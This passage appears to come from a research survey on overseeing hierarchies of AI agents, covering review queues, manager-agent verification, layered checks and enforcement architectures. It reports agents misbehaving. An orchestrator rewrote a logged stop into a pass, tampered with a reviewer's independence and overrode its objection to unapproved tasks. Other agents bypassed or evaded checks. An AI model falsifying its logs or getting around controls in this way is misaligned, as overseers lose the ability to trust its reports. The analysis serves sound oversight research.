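Tests can also stop errors before a reviewer sees them, and a failed test shows the reviewer where to look. The hypothetical company would be better off with an automatic refund test, even if its reviewers then read less code. This is compatible with Romanchuk and Bondar's claim, which is about understanding, because a company's errors can become rarer while its reviewers understand less. They also assume that reviewers get no extra time. If the company keeps the number of changes constant, its reviewers can use the time saved by tests to read more closely.

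### The cost of auditing everything

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a proposal for governing agents that belong to different owners, calculates how long a complete audit would take. Its example is a job built from 50 small services, each of which depends on three others, making 150 links. At five minutes per link, one auditor would need 12.5 hours. Auditing four such jobs, with 600 links, would take 50 hours, although the agents might finish all four in under two hours. To check everything within those two hours, a company would need 25 auditors.

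The five-minute figure is an assumption, and the total changes in proportion to it. Ruan and Zhang say the burden grows faster than proportionally in the number of jobs, services and dependencies, but their formula multiplies the three, so doubling any one of them doubles the work. Proportional growth is still a serious problem if a company can double its agents in a day but needs months to hire and train auditors. The formula also implies that auditing one link in ten reduces the work by 90%.

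More time doesn't help if the auditor has no access. If a partner company owns half the services, Ruan and Zhang estimate that the auditor can inspect only about half the links. The hypothetical company would face this limit with its translation firm. Even a complete audit of the links wouldn't show whether the code inside each service is correct.

### A queue for two reviewers

With escalation, people see only selected cases. But these cases arrive at irregular times, so some may have to wait even when the reviewers have enough hours in total. Besanson models this with a standard formula from queueing theory.

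Suppose the hypothetical company has two reviewers who take an average of six minutes per case. Together they can handle 20 cases an hour. If ρ is the share of this capacity in use, then

mean wait = 6 × ρ² / (1 − ρ²) minutes.

Each of the twelve production lines escalates 0.7 cases an hour, for a total of 8.4. That makes ρ = 8.4 / 20 = 0.42 and ρ² = 0.176, so the mean wait is 6 × 0.176 / 0.824, or about 1.3 minutes. The same model gives the share of cases still waiting for a reviewer after ten minutes.

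| Cases per hour | Capacity in use | Mean wait | Still waiting after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 | 42% | 1.3 minutes | 4% |
| 16.8 | 84% | 14 minutes | 45% |
| 19 | 95% | 56 minutes | 78% |
| 20 | 100% | no stable value | no stable value |

If the company doubles its lines to 24, the number of cases doubles, but the wait becomes eleven times as long. At 20 cases an hour, the queue has no stable length because the reviewers have no spare time to catch up after a busy spell.

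Whether a wait is acceptable depends on how long the action can still be stopped or undone, which Besanson calls the reversibility window. In one of Besanson's examples, a purchase of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a person's decision. A reviewer who received 8.4 such cases an hour would start nearly all of them within ten minutes of their arrival. At 16.8 cases an hour, almost half would run out of time before the review began, and some others would run out during it.

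If no reviewer decides in time, SARC refuses the action. Allowing it by default would remove human control when reviewers are busiest. But refusal also blocks legitimate purchases, and an agent that retries adds another case to the queue. Refusing expired cases shortens the queue for the rest, so fewer would time out than the table suggests, but only because the system had refused others without review.

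Besanson's remedies include adding reviewers and banning the type of action outright. At 16.8 cases an hour, a third reviewer would cut the mean wait from 14 minutes to 1.4. Halving the number of cases instead would cut it to 1.3. One way to do that is to tell the agents the rules in advance, so that they propose fewer actions that need a decision. Besanson also suggests escalating earlier, which leaves more time for each case, but warns that stricter triggers produce more cases, so this remedy could lengthen the queue.

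The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, which is doubtful for a hierarchy. One unclear sentence in the tax rule could make several lines escalate within minutes. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) therefore requires enough oversight capacity for peak load, not just average load.

The formula also counts a case as done once the reviewer finishes with it, whether or not they understood it. If a careful review takes 10.8 minutes instead of six, two reviewers can handle only 11 cases an hour. The mean wait then rises to 14 minutes when 8.4 cases arrive an hour, and at 16.8 an hour the reviewers can't keep up. If they give each case a single minute, they can handle 120 an hour and the queue almost disappears. A short queue can therefore mean either that reviewers have enough time or that they are no longer reviewing carefully.

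### Sorting by risk and sampling

Most proposals reserve people's attention for the cases that need it most. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes this as balancing the burden of interrupting a person against the risk of an irreversible error. In the hypothetical company, a spelling correction in a manual could go through automatically, while a change to the tax calculation would wait for approval.

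*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) tried a scheme of this kind on 11 appeals against refusals to cover medical treatment. The system sent six to mandatory review and five to a queue from which people check 10%. On average, reviewers would see 6.5 cases instead of 11. Eleven cases are too few to show whether the sorting was right. In two of the five cases in the 10% queue, the refusal was upheld, which can matter a great deal to the patient even when the decision is clear under the rules.

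A more general weakness of sorting is that the system has to identify risky cases before anyone has reviewed them. A silent defect passes the available tests and looks like ordinary work, so the refund error could easily have gone into the low-risk group.

How much people must review also depends on the system they oversee, and even systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study called READY, in which two systems working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. For the hypothetical company's 242 weekly tasks, that would mean about 95 reviews with the first system and 72 with the second.

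Random sampling can catch errors that sorting misses, because any item may be selected. It is useful for estimating error rates but unreliable for catching particular errors. If two of the week's changes are faulty, a 10% sample has a 19% chance of including at least one. If the reviewer notices only 39% of the faults they see, as in the experiment with silent defects, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 8%. Over three months, however, the company would examine about 300 changes, enough for a useful estimate of how often its lines make errors that reviewers can recognize. Sampling therefore suits owners who are responsible for a whole line and work that the company can correct later, but it is a weak safeguard for payments and emails to customers.

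### Load limits, planted errors and slower agents

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, set separately for each risk level and time period. Once cases exceed that load, the company has to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. If the hypothetical company capped its two reviewers at 12 cases an hour, the mean wait would stay at about 3.4 minutes. In a busy hour, it could pause the lines that write manuals and keep the tax calculation running.

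*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch, because a cap on cases doesn't show whether reviewers understand them. It also suggests deciding old cases again with plenty of time and comparing the results with decisions made under normal load. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent or reverse its actions, since a person who can only approve can do little about the problems they notice.

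Planted errors measure reviewers' detection rate directly, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 8 of 20, the estimated rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. At 10.8 minutes each, the 20 errors would also take 3.6 hours to review. The company has to make sure that any planted errors the reviewers miss never take effect. The test also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, so catching wrong tax rates doesn't show that reviewers would notice missing refunds.

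Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, but the evidence is mixed. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues improved after they saw their own results, which is a reason to tell reviewers what they missed. However, the extra caution after a visible failure seemed to disappear after one correct task. If that finding holds up, an occasional planted error will do little to keep reviewers alert between tests.

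*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also lists figures to track, including the age of the queue, the time spent on each case and how often reviewers overrule the agent. The time spent on each case is probably one of the more useful. Participants who fixed a silent defect went without typing for 62% of the task, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Overall typing speed and mouse movement didn't distinguish the two groups, and eye movements and heart rate didn't do so reliably. A company that judged reviewers by visible activity could penalize those who stop to think.

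*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends all these controls but gives no test results for them. Slowing the agents has the clearest effect, because it directly reduces the number of decisions, and it works even if nobody knows which cases are risky. The company would lose some of the speed it bought the agents for, but it would lose less if it slowed only actions that it can't reverse. Task agents could keep editing and testing their own copies of the code at full speed, while releases, payments and messages to customers wait for a reviewer. Manager agents could also review the work first, but this would save people time only if the managers catch errors that people would otherwise have to find.

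## Whether manager agents catch the errors below them

A manager agent has two jobs that are easy to confuse. *Coordination* means assigning tasks, keeping them in order and recording that they are finished. *Verification* means checking that the finished work is right. In the invented company, manager 1 coordinates when it marks the tax rounding as done because task agent 7 said it was, and verifies when it opens the file, runs the tests itself and compares the result with the tax rule. Only verification saves people review time, and the evidence so far suggests manager agents do much less of it than their reports imply.

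### Finished tasks and finished products

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) tested AI managers in a simulator called MA-Gym. Its 20 workflows include a marketing campaign, a contract negotiation and a university accreditation. Each starts with a graph of tasks and a team of AI workers and simulated people. The manager can take up to 100 actions to split tasks, assign them, send messages and inspect results. Each workflow should produce 10 to 25 deliverables, and a language model uses written criteria to judge whether they exist and meet the requirements.

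OpenAI's GPT-5 managed every workflow in three ways, with five runs each. In the first, it reasoned before each action. In the second, it assigned all tasks at the start and did nothing more. In the third, the simulator picked its actions at random. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Way of managing | Goals achieved | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before each action | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigning everything at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |
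| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |

The reasoning manager completed about 80% of its tasks but earned only 31% of the points for deliverables. The two figures measure different things, but the gap shows that a list of completed tasks is poor evidence that the product is finished.

Active management also did worse on goals than assigning the work and not intervening, partly because tasks often waited for a simulated person and the limit on actions could end a run early. But the active manager broke fewer rules, especially in workflows with many documents to check, where it scored 0.579 for following rules, compared with 0.419.

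Across its runs, the reasoning manager, GPT-5, assigned tasks 2,882 times and asked about their status 15 times. The older GPT-4.1 asked 126 times and achieved fewer goals, so asking more often doesn't make a better manager. A status query is a weak check because it returns only what the worker reports. The published counts leave out how often the managers opened finished work, which would measure verification better. The workers were simulated, a model did the grading, and stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.

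### 247 checks and four stops

More recent evidence comes from real work with a newer model. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) analyzed logs of their own projects with Claude Code from September and October 2026. The analysis covered nine features (self-contained pieces of work) in seven projects. Four were software, including a numerical solver, and the other five were books, a research dossier and the study's own paper. Claude Opus 5 produced all but 21 of the 4,483 responses in the surviving transcripts.

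In this workflow, the user approves a specification, a plan and a task list before any work starts. A reviewing agent with read-only access to files checks each document against a fixed list of defects. An orchestrator, which acts as a manager agent, then gives each task to a new task agent, with a list of the files that agent may change.

Before each round of work, the orchestrator records the path, size and modification time of every file in the project folder. After each block of tasks, it records them again and compares the two lists. If a file has changed and no completed task declared it, the round must stop. This check resembles the search for undeclared changes in the company's week of 246 completions, but here the orchestrator runs the check, judges the result and writes the log entry, and almost nothing except its instructions makes it do so honestly.

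The agents finished 288 of the 581 tasks planned for the nine features. The orchestrator reported undeclared changes in 11 of its 247 block checks.

| Source of the undeclared change | Checks | Rounds that the check stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-sync software | 6 | 3 |
| Orchestrator, acting for the authors | 3 | 0 |
| A verification command that rebuilt files | 1 | 0 |
| A task agent that ran an extra syntax check | 1 | 1 |

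People or the sync software caused nine of the 11 cases, although in one of them the logs disagree about whether the authors had asked for the change. The task agents left one undeclared change in the project folder, and the check caught it. They also broke other rules, for example by deleting temporary folders without confirmation and rewriting code nobody had asked them to change.

The orchestrator was the less reliable agent. During work on a technical book, it logged a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script changed the wrong row, so the stop remained in the log. The orchestrator still went on to check the next block four minutes later, with no message from the authors in between. The undeclared change was harmless, because the authors had ordered most of it and made the rest themselves. But if the script had worked, an auditor reading the log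 would have seen no stop.

On at least three occasions, the orchestrator took a new baseline after files had changed outside any task. Later comparisons started from the altered files, so they couldn't detect those changes. Two of these baselines followed requests from the authors. The orchestrator took the third after restoring a whole folder that the sync software had moved to the trash. Abdo and Brom also found undeclared changes in checks that the orchestrator had passed. They didn't count these, because whether a change the authors had authorized should qualify is a matter of judgment, so the 11 reported cases are a minimum.

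The reviewing agent was meant to judge each document without commentary from the orchestrator. But 39 of the 81 recorded prompts to it included text written by the orchestrator, such as summaries of earlier findings and claims that they had been dealt with. In the invented company, the equivalent would be manager 1 asking for an independent review of the tax calculation and adding that it had already fixed the rounding.

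The reviewer's findings also did not always have an effect. The orchestrator once asked the authors whether to keep the original figures in a chapter or replace them. It took an ambiguous reply as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. Within two minutes, the orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them out without asking the authors. The authors later had the replacement reversed.

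Another incident in the same project is closer to the refund error. In four tasks of one round, a task agent noted that the text of a chapter never referred to two of its figures. Coordination worked, since the orchestrator copied the note into its log each time, but no agent treated it as a reason to fix anything. Nobody acted on it until the authors read the chapter themselves.

It's hard to say how good the reviewer was, because nobody established how many of the defects it reported were real. On first review, it reported a defect serious enough to block progress in 15 of 20 documents. All but five of its 111 reports listed at least one problem. It also reported a blocking defect in six of the 30 repeat reviews that followed a report without one. Either the revisions had introduced new defects or the earlier reviews had missed old ones.

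The study has no comparison group, so it can't show what the checks prevented. Its authors designed the workflow, were its only users and supplied all the cases. Claude Code classified the causes from logs that Claude Code had written, and no second person repeated the classification. The orchestrator saved inventories only for whole rounds, so nobody can recompute the 247 checks. These limits weaken the counts much more than the incidents, since a transcript of one attempt to rewrite a stop shows that a manager agent can do this, though not how often it happens.

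### A manager built on the same model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is a longer trial of a single pair of agents. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and later in New York and London. It found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees trying to talk it into bad deals. In the first phase, it lost money through careless discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added an agent called Seymour Cash as chief executive. Seymour Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval.

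Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but Seymour Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which gave up the full price of an item. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, roughly one in nine, and approved the rest. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have become profitable despite having Seymour Cash as its chief executive.

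Claudius and its manager, Seymour Cash, ran on the same underlying model, to which Anthropic attributes many of their shared weaknesses. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large onion delivery in advance, both agents were ready to sign, although a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Seymour Cash cancelled the deal after another employee pointed out the law. The manager had the authority and opportunity to stop the contract, but both agents lacked the relevant legal knowledge.

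Fixed procedures helped more than the manager, Seymour Cash. Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, and its offers became more realistic. This procedure added information from outside the model, while Seymour Cash mostly added a second opinion from the same model. The trial can't separate these effects cleanly, because Anthropic also changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the second phase, and the employees gradually lost interest in haggling.

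### What a central manager adds

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of agent arrangements. It covers 260 configurations of nine models, five arrangements and six sets of tasks, all with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. In the independent arrangement, several agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralized arrangement, an orchestrator assigned the work and cross-checked the results. In the decentralized arrangement, agents debated as equals. The hybrid arrangement had an orchestrator but also let workers message each other directly.

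| Arrangement | Trace-level error factor | Tasks solved | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | none |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 58% |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 263% |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 285% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 515% |

The trace-level error factor in the first column estimates, from the text in the agents' traces, how much extra work arose because coordination failed. It is 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 with an orchestrator, which seems to be a strong case for managers. However, the factor is not a ratio of wrong answers. A single agent failed on 53.4% of the tasks, so independent agents could not have failed 17 times as often.

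The differences are small when measured by failed tasks. Kim and colleagues report that teams fail about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. Their average success rates imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for agents under an orchestrator. The orchestrator roughly made up for the damage done by splitting the work, but took almost four times as many turns as a single agent. In their statistical model, the trace-level factor had no significant effect on success once they accounted for other features of the arrangements.

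*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* shows what a checking manager could achieve under ideal conditions. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) assumes that *n* agents do separate parts of a job, that each part contains an error with probability *p*, and that one surviving error spoils the result. Without checks, the job fails with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a manager catches a share *d* of the errors, *p* falls to *p*(1 − *d*). Suppose each of manager 1's twenty task agents has a 2% chance of making an error. Without checks, the chance of at least one uncaught error is 33%. If the manager catches three quarters of the errors, that chance falls to about 10%.

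The drop from 17.2 to 4.4 doesn't confirm the theorem, though it would correspond to a detection rate of 74%. In the theorem, a team can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent, and Kim and colleagues' main experiments used no more than four agents, so their factor of 17.2 must measure something else. The theorem also assumes that errors are independent and that the manager catches the same share of them on every part of the job.

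Orchestrators did catch some kinds of error. Systems with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis. The largest improvement was in forgotten context, where an agent ignores a fact established earlier. These errors affected 15.8 to 25.2% of single agents' work, but 8.3% of work under an orchestrator. Accumulated calculation errors, such as the tax rounding, fell least, from a range of 20.9 to 24.1% for single agents to 18.3% under an orchestrator.

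The benefit also depends on the job. In financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and regulation separately, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a planning game where each step depends on the one before, it cut the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. On software repairs, the closest match to the invented company, the success rate was 52.2% with one agent and 50.6% with an orchestrator. Each configuration had only 20 tasks, too few to detect a difference of that size.

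In tests on web research, centralized teams did better with strong workers than with a strong orchestrator, for all three model families. Cursor did the opposite when rebuilding SQLite, pairing a strong planner with cheap workers, and got similar quality at an eighth of the cost. The two findings may be compatible, because rebuilding a known program allows frequent testing, which quickly exposes weak workers' mistakes. In web research, a worker's mistake may reach the orchestrator as a plausible sentence with nothing to test it against.

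Managers can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the instructions of the first agent in a team and measured how many others adopted it. The error advanced one agent at a time in chains, but in denser networks agents received it from several others at once, and each repetition made adoption more likely. If one repetition has a 30% chance of leading an agent to adopt the error, three independent ones have a 66% chance.

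Errors spread easily this way in a hierarchy because all instructions come from the top. Suppose the program agent misreads the tax rule and passes the mistake to its managers. Manager 1 then receives twenty reports that agree with each other and with its own instructions. The agreement looks like confirmation, even though all twenty reports repeat the same mistake.

### Tiers of medical reviewers

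More layers of checking might still catch what one manager misses. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), by a different team with the same first author, describes such a system for medicine. Its three tiers are modeled on nurses, physicians and specialists. Up to three agents in the first tier assess a case, and each reports the risk, its confidence, its reasons and whether to escalate. One request to escalate is enough, though the next tier can send the case back. The second tier has up to two agents and the third has one. A final agent reads all the opinions and decides.

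The system did better than the strongest alternatives on four of five safety benchmarks, mostly by small margins. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave an appropriate response to 64.6% of difficult medical prompts, compared with 60.6% for the next best method, but its score varied by 3.8 points between runs. On ethical decisions in triage, it scored 62.0% and the runners-up scored 57.1%. The largest reported gain was 8.2%, with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

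In the same test, Kim and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They had five agents running the same model answer each question and took the majority answer. Majority voting scored lower than a single agent on three of the five benchmarks, including a drop from 90.8% to 85.2% on multiple-choice safety questions. Since the extra answers lowered scores on those benchmarks, any benefit of the tiers must come from how they divide and discuss the work.

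The team also removed each tier in turn. Safety fell most without the first tier and least without the third. This supports checking work early, but removing the first tier takes away three agents and removing the third takes away only one, so the test doesn't compare equal amounts of checking. A second test avoids this problem. With the strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones above, the system was almost as safe as with the strongest models everywhere. The reverse order was clearly worse. Like the results on strong workers, this suggests that a company should use its best models close to where the work is done.

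The higher tiers depend on the agents below them to notice problems. The system often asked for a human even when it was more than 90% confident in its assessment, because it had judged the case to be dangerous. A case that looks safe to every agent in the first tier never reaches the second. In the invented company, the refund error would likewise have stayed in the lowest tier if no test had failed.

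In a trial with 20 triage cases, feedback from clinicians raised the system's correct decisions from eight (40%) to twelve (60%). The clinicians corrected mistakes that had passed through every tier. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may make correlated errors when they share an underlying model. Their agents also judged single cases instead of managing other agents' work, so the results apply to a chain of managers only by analogy.

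### Why a third layer may add little

The usual argument for more layers rests on multiplying their miss rates. Suppose a task agent, its manager and the program agent each check the task agent's work in turn, and each misses 20% of errors. If the misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of errors survive all three checks.

Now suppose that 10% of all errors are invisible to every layer, because all three run on the same model and have never learned the relevant fact. Each layer still misses 20% of errors in total. Half of its misses are the invisible ones, and the rest come from the visible 90%, of which it misses one in nine. The share that survives all three is

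0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%.

Starting with 1,000 errors, the two cases develop like this:

| Errors remaining | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| after one layer | 200 | 200 |
| after two layers | 40 | 111 |
| after three layers | 8 | 101 |
| after four layers | 2 | 100 |

The first layer is equally useful in both cases. With a shared blind spot, the third removes only ten errors and the fourth removes one. The company can't tell the two cases apart by testing its layers separately, since each one catches 80% of errors either way. It would have to give the same errors to all three layers and count how many all three miss.

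The 10% is an illustration, and none of the experiments here measured the real figure. The onion contract shows that shared blind spots exist, but one contract is little evidence of how large they are.

The 20% figure may be too optimistic for the upper layers, because they see less. Manager 1 can open the failed refund test, but the program agent receives a report that omits it, so the program agent will always miss that error, whatever model it runs on. Any layer that reads only the summary from below will miss every error the summary leaves out. People above the hierarchy face the same problem, and they may look less closely after seeing three recorded approvals, which would worsen the responsibility vacuum.

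Layers also cause problems in the other direction. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson assumed that only a fraction α of a subordinate's work in a company serves the superior's aims. One reason is that messages change as they pass from person to person, as psychologists had shown by having people retell a story in turn. Across *k* handoffs, the fraction that still serves the aims at the top is αᵏ. Williamson used this *control loss* to explain why a company can't keep growing by adding ranks.

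The invented company has three handoffs between the head of product and a task agent. If each preserves 95% of the intent, about 86% (0.95³) reaches the task agent. The sixty task agents then do as much useful work as 51 agents that understood the order perfectly. With a fourth handoff, only 81% of the intent would reach them.

Nobody has measured α for AI agents, and it probably varies by layer and by order. A program agent that copies the head of product's exact words to each manager loses less than one that rewrites them. The model also treats the loss as permanent, though a task agent can ask a question or notice that an instruction makes no sense. Still, the model explains how work can go wrong even when every agent below the top does what its superior asked, as when the program agent leaves refunds out of its goals.

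### Checks that don't share the blind spot

Defenders of layered checking can reply that the 10.1% comes from using one model with one set of evidence. A company could address different parts of the problem by giving its manager agents a different model from its task agents, running tests that neither wrote, and letting the manager agents see the work itself.

A different model helps to the extent that its errors differ. If it catches half of the errors that the first model always misses, the share that survives falls from 10.1% to about 5.1%. It is unclear how well this works in practice. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Mixed teams under an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than comparable teams made up only of the strong model, while mixed teams whose agents worked as equals scored 2 points higher. But mixing often meant replacing a strong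 model with a weaker one, and the test counted solved tasks, not caught errors. Different models may also share many mistakes if they were trained on much of the same text.

A cheaper version of this idea is to have the same model review the work in a fresh session. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment by Tae-Eun Song in which a review in a new session found more planted errors than a second review in the original session, but did not differ significantly from a single review there. A fresh session may remove the influence of the earlier conversation, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.

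Independent tests can catch errors that the agents miss. A refund test fails whenever the software ignores refunds, no matter how many agents judge the code to be right. The research procedure in Anthropic's shop had a similar effect, because supplier prices came from outside the model. But if manager 1 writes the test from the same misread tax rule that it gave to task agent 7, the test isn't independent and the wrong code will pass. For the tax job, somebody should derive the expected amounts from the ministry's own text. This only has to be done once, and the amounts can then be used to check thousands of later changes.

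Direct access to evidence helps managers catch errors that summaries leave out. Abdo and Brom's check caught the task agent's stray files because it compared the folder with the list of declared changes instead of relying on the agent's report. The exit codes that Dai and colleagues recorded similarly exposed failed tests. A manager can see this evidence without reading twenty full traces if software attaches the test results and the list of changed files to every report.

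Evidence doesn't help if the manager can set it aside, as the orchestrator did with the stop it had logged and with the reviewer's objection. Abdo and Brom therefore propose that software outside the model run the checks and enforce the stops, but they haven't tested this.

A company could measure its own blind spot by planting errors in its task agents' work and counting how many get past the program agent. This applies the method proposed for human reviewers to the whole chain. If three layers each miss 20% of errors, about one planted error in 100 should get through if the misses are independent, and about ten in 100 if the layers share the blind spot in the example. The company could also use the errors that get through to decide which kinds of test to add first.

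## Governance architectures for several layers of agents

An *enforcement point* is a place where software or a person can check an action and stop it before it takes effect. Proposals for governing agent hierarchies differ mainly in where they put these points and in who supervises the agents. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the orchestrator ran the checks itself and tried to rewrite a stop it had logged. Most of the proposals are meant to prevent this.

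### Instructions and controls

An instruction is text that an agent reads, such as "do not release software without approval". The agent may follow it, misread it or ignore it. A control is software that runs outside the agent, that the agent can't edit, and that works whatever the agent decides. For example, a release server can reject every request without a valid approval, even when the agent has misread or ignored the instruction.

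Even an instruction that agents nearly always follow will fail at scale. If the invented company's task agents ignored a rule in 1% of their 2,400 tool calls, the tax job would contain 24 breaches. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week project that ran into this problem. A software engineering professor had agents build a system that makes documents accessible to people with disabilities. The professor gave the orchestrator written templates for briefing other agents, but had to add compiler checks and automatic tests that block faulty changes.

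Instructions can still improve agents' work. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, placed a governance procedure of about 5,200 characters before tasks from a healthcare benchmark. With the procedure, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly handled 40% of requests for advance approval of treatment, up from 24%. A written definition of "done" for each case, based on the applicable policy, raised the share to 68%. On a weaker open model, the long procedure lowered the average score from 0.431 to 0.393, while one sentence telling the model to check that its entries had been saved raised it to 0.590. Each group had only 5 to 25 tasks, so the effect sizes are uncertain. The benchmark also measured whether agents finished the job correctly, not whether they respected limits that got in their way.

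Some settings that appear to restrict an agent do not actually do so. Jiang and Lysenko (2026) found in *Instant Software Factories* that a list of the tools an agent may use did not by itself enforce its permissions on the code-hosting site GitHub, so their setup procedure tests each restriction. The company could do the same by having a task agent attempt a forbidden release in a safe copy of the system.

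### Why put control in the orchestrator

The orchestrator seems a natural enforcement point because it has a wide view of the work. Manager 1 has information about which task agent is supposed to edit which file and why, and about what is happening in its other lines of work. It can withhold a risky task before any agent acts on it. It can also detect a bad combination of harmless steps, such as one agent reading customer records and another preparing a message to an outside address.

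Existing products mostly put human oversight in the orchestration layer. Telukunta and colleagues used public documentation to rate 22 tools for operating agents. All seven orchestration products fully supported at least one kind of human oversight, such as approval steps. Only one of the nine monitoring products did, and none of the six products that filter or route requests did. A company that wants to add human approval of releases soon will probably start with its orchestration software.

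### Faramesh's argument against the orchestrator

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, argues that an orchestrator can't guarantee authorization at all. The argument has three premises:

1. An orchestrator turns reasoning into proposed actions.
2. Nothing in the orchestration layer stands between a proposed action and its execution.
3. Authorization requires a decision about the specific action when it is about to run, at a point that no action can avoid.

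If all three hold, an orchestrator can influence what agents propose but can't ensure that a forbidden action never runs.

The first premise applies to orchestrators that are agents. Manager 1 is a language model that writes orders and reads reports. If task agent 7 has its own password for the repository, it can edit a file without the request going through manager 1.

The second premise is too strong as a claim about orchestration software in general. Fatmi lists AutoGen, a framework for building agent teams, among the systems that cannot refuse an action once an agent has proposed it, but Telukunta and colleagues say AutoGen fully supports human oversight. Both may be partly right, because a framework can pause a call that passes through it and still be unable to stop an agent that reaches the tool by another route.

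The third premise is the most convincing. Suppose manager 1 approves a plan at nine and the edit happens at eleven. By then the budget may be gone, or another line may have locked the file. A check at the moment of the edit can catch either change.

To make this check, Faramesh first converts the proposed action into a standard record of who is acting, on what, and with which settings. "Deploy the payments service to production" and a tool call to "release" the same service produce the same record, so an agent can't get around a rule by rewording its request. The software then compares the record with the rules and the current state of the system, and returns permit, defer or deny. A permit is a signed token that contains the record's hash, and the tool rejects any request without a matching token. A deferred action waits, for instance until a person approves it, and the software then evaluates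 it again. If the software crashes or runs out of time, the action doesn't run.

In Fatmi's test of a prototype on one computer, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds. Fatmi also made 10,000 attempts each to call a tool directly, through different software, and with a reused permit, and none succeeded. But Fatmi had set up the tools to require permits, so the results don't cover a tool that also accepts an ordinary password.

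One reported figure is also hard to reconcile with these zeros. Fatmi defines coverage as the share of attempts that either had a valid permit or did not run, and reports 0.9993 for normal operation. By that definition, seven attempts in 10,000 ran without a valid permit, or one or two of the company's 2,400 calls. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, which doesn't explain why any of them ran.

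### An orchestrator that holds the credentials

A defender of orchestrators can reply by distinguishing the model from its *runtime*, the software that carries out the model's tool calls. If only the runtime has the password for the repository, task agent 7 can request an edit but can't make one itself, and every request passes through software that can refuse it. Such a runtime would satisfy Fatmi's third premise.

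Fatmi's own design allows for this. One version builds the check into the agent runtime, and orchestration frameworks can embed "an equivalent enforcement hook". Fatmi also recommends issuing credentials only after the check returns a permit. Fatmi holds that an orchestrator with such a hook has merely rebuilt the same boundary under another name. That may be so, but it still means that orchestration software can do the job. Fatmi's argument still supports a narrower but important point: the model that plans the work should not authorize it, and the software that does authorize it must control every route to the tools.

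Keeping the credentials in the runtime works only if manager 1 cannot reach them. A manager agent with command-line access to the runtime's machine might read the stored password or change the rules. An intruder who takes over the runtime gains every credential in it. If each of the company's three managers has a separate runtime, no runtime can detect edits pending under another manager.

A separate service such as Faramesh makes it easier to keep managers away from the rules and to cover all three of them at once. But Fatmi also assumes that the tools obey the service's decisions and that no action bypasses it. With either arrangement, somebody has to find and close every other way into the repository, which is likely to be most of the practical work.

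### Intervening before the tool call

Tallam's Five-Plane architecture adds enforcement points earlier in the agent's work. Its "reasoning plane" determines what is allowed, and four kinds of existing system enforce this: the network, the identity service, the machines that run the agents, and the data stores. The reasoning plane can intervene at seven *mediation points*.

| Mediation point | In the tax job |
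|---|---|
| Plan formation | task agent 7 decides how to change the rounding |
| Context retrieval | it requests the tax rule and the existing code |
| Tool selection | it chooses the file editor |
| Argument generation | it writes the new line of code |
| Action commit | the edit reaches the repository |
| Output return | the editor's response goes back to the agent |
| Audit emission | the system seals the record of the edit |

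At these points it can pause the agent, escalate the decision, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the proposed action, defer it until a condition holds, or roll back what has already happened. Tallam treats an ordinary allow-or-deny check as a special case with one mediation point and two possible answers.

Checks at the early points help when every step is allowed but the sequence isn't, as when an agent reads a confidential file and then emails a supplier. Faramesh could refuse the email if its record of the current state included the file access, but only after the agent had read the file. Checking the whole plan before it runs could stop the agent from opening the file.

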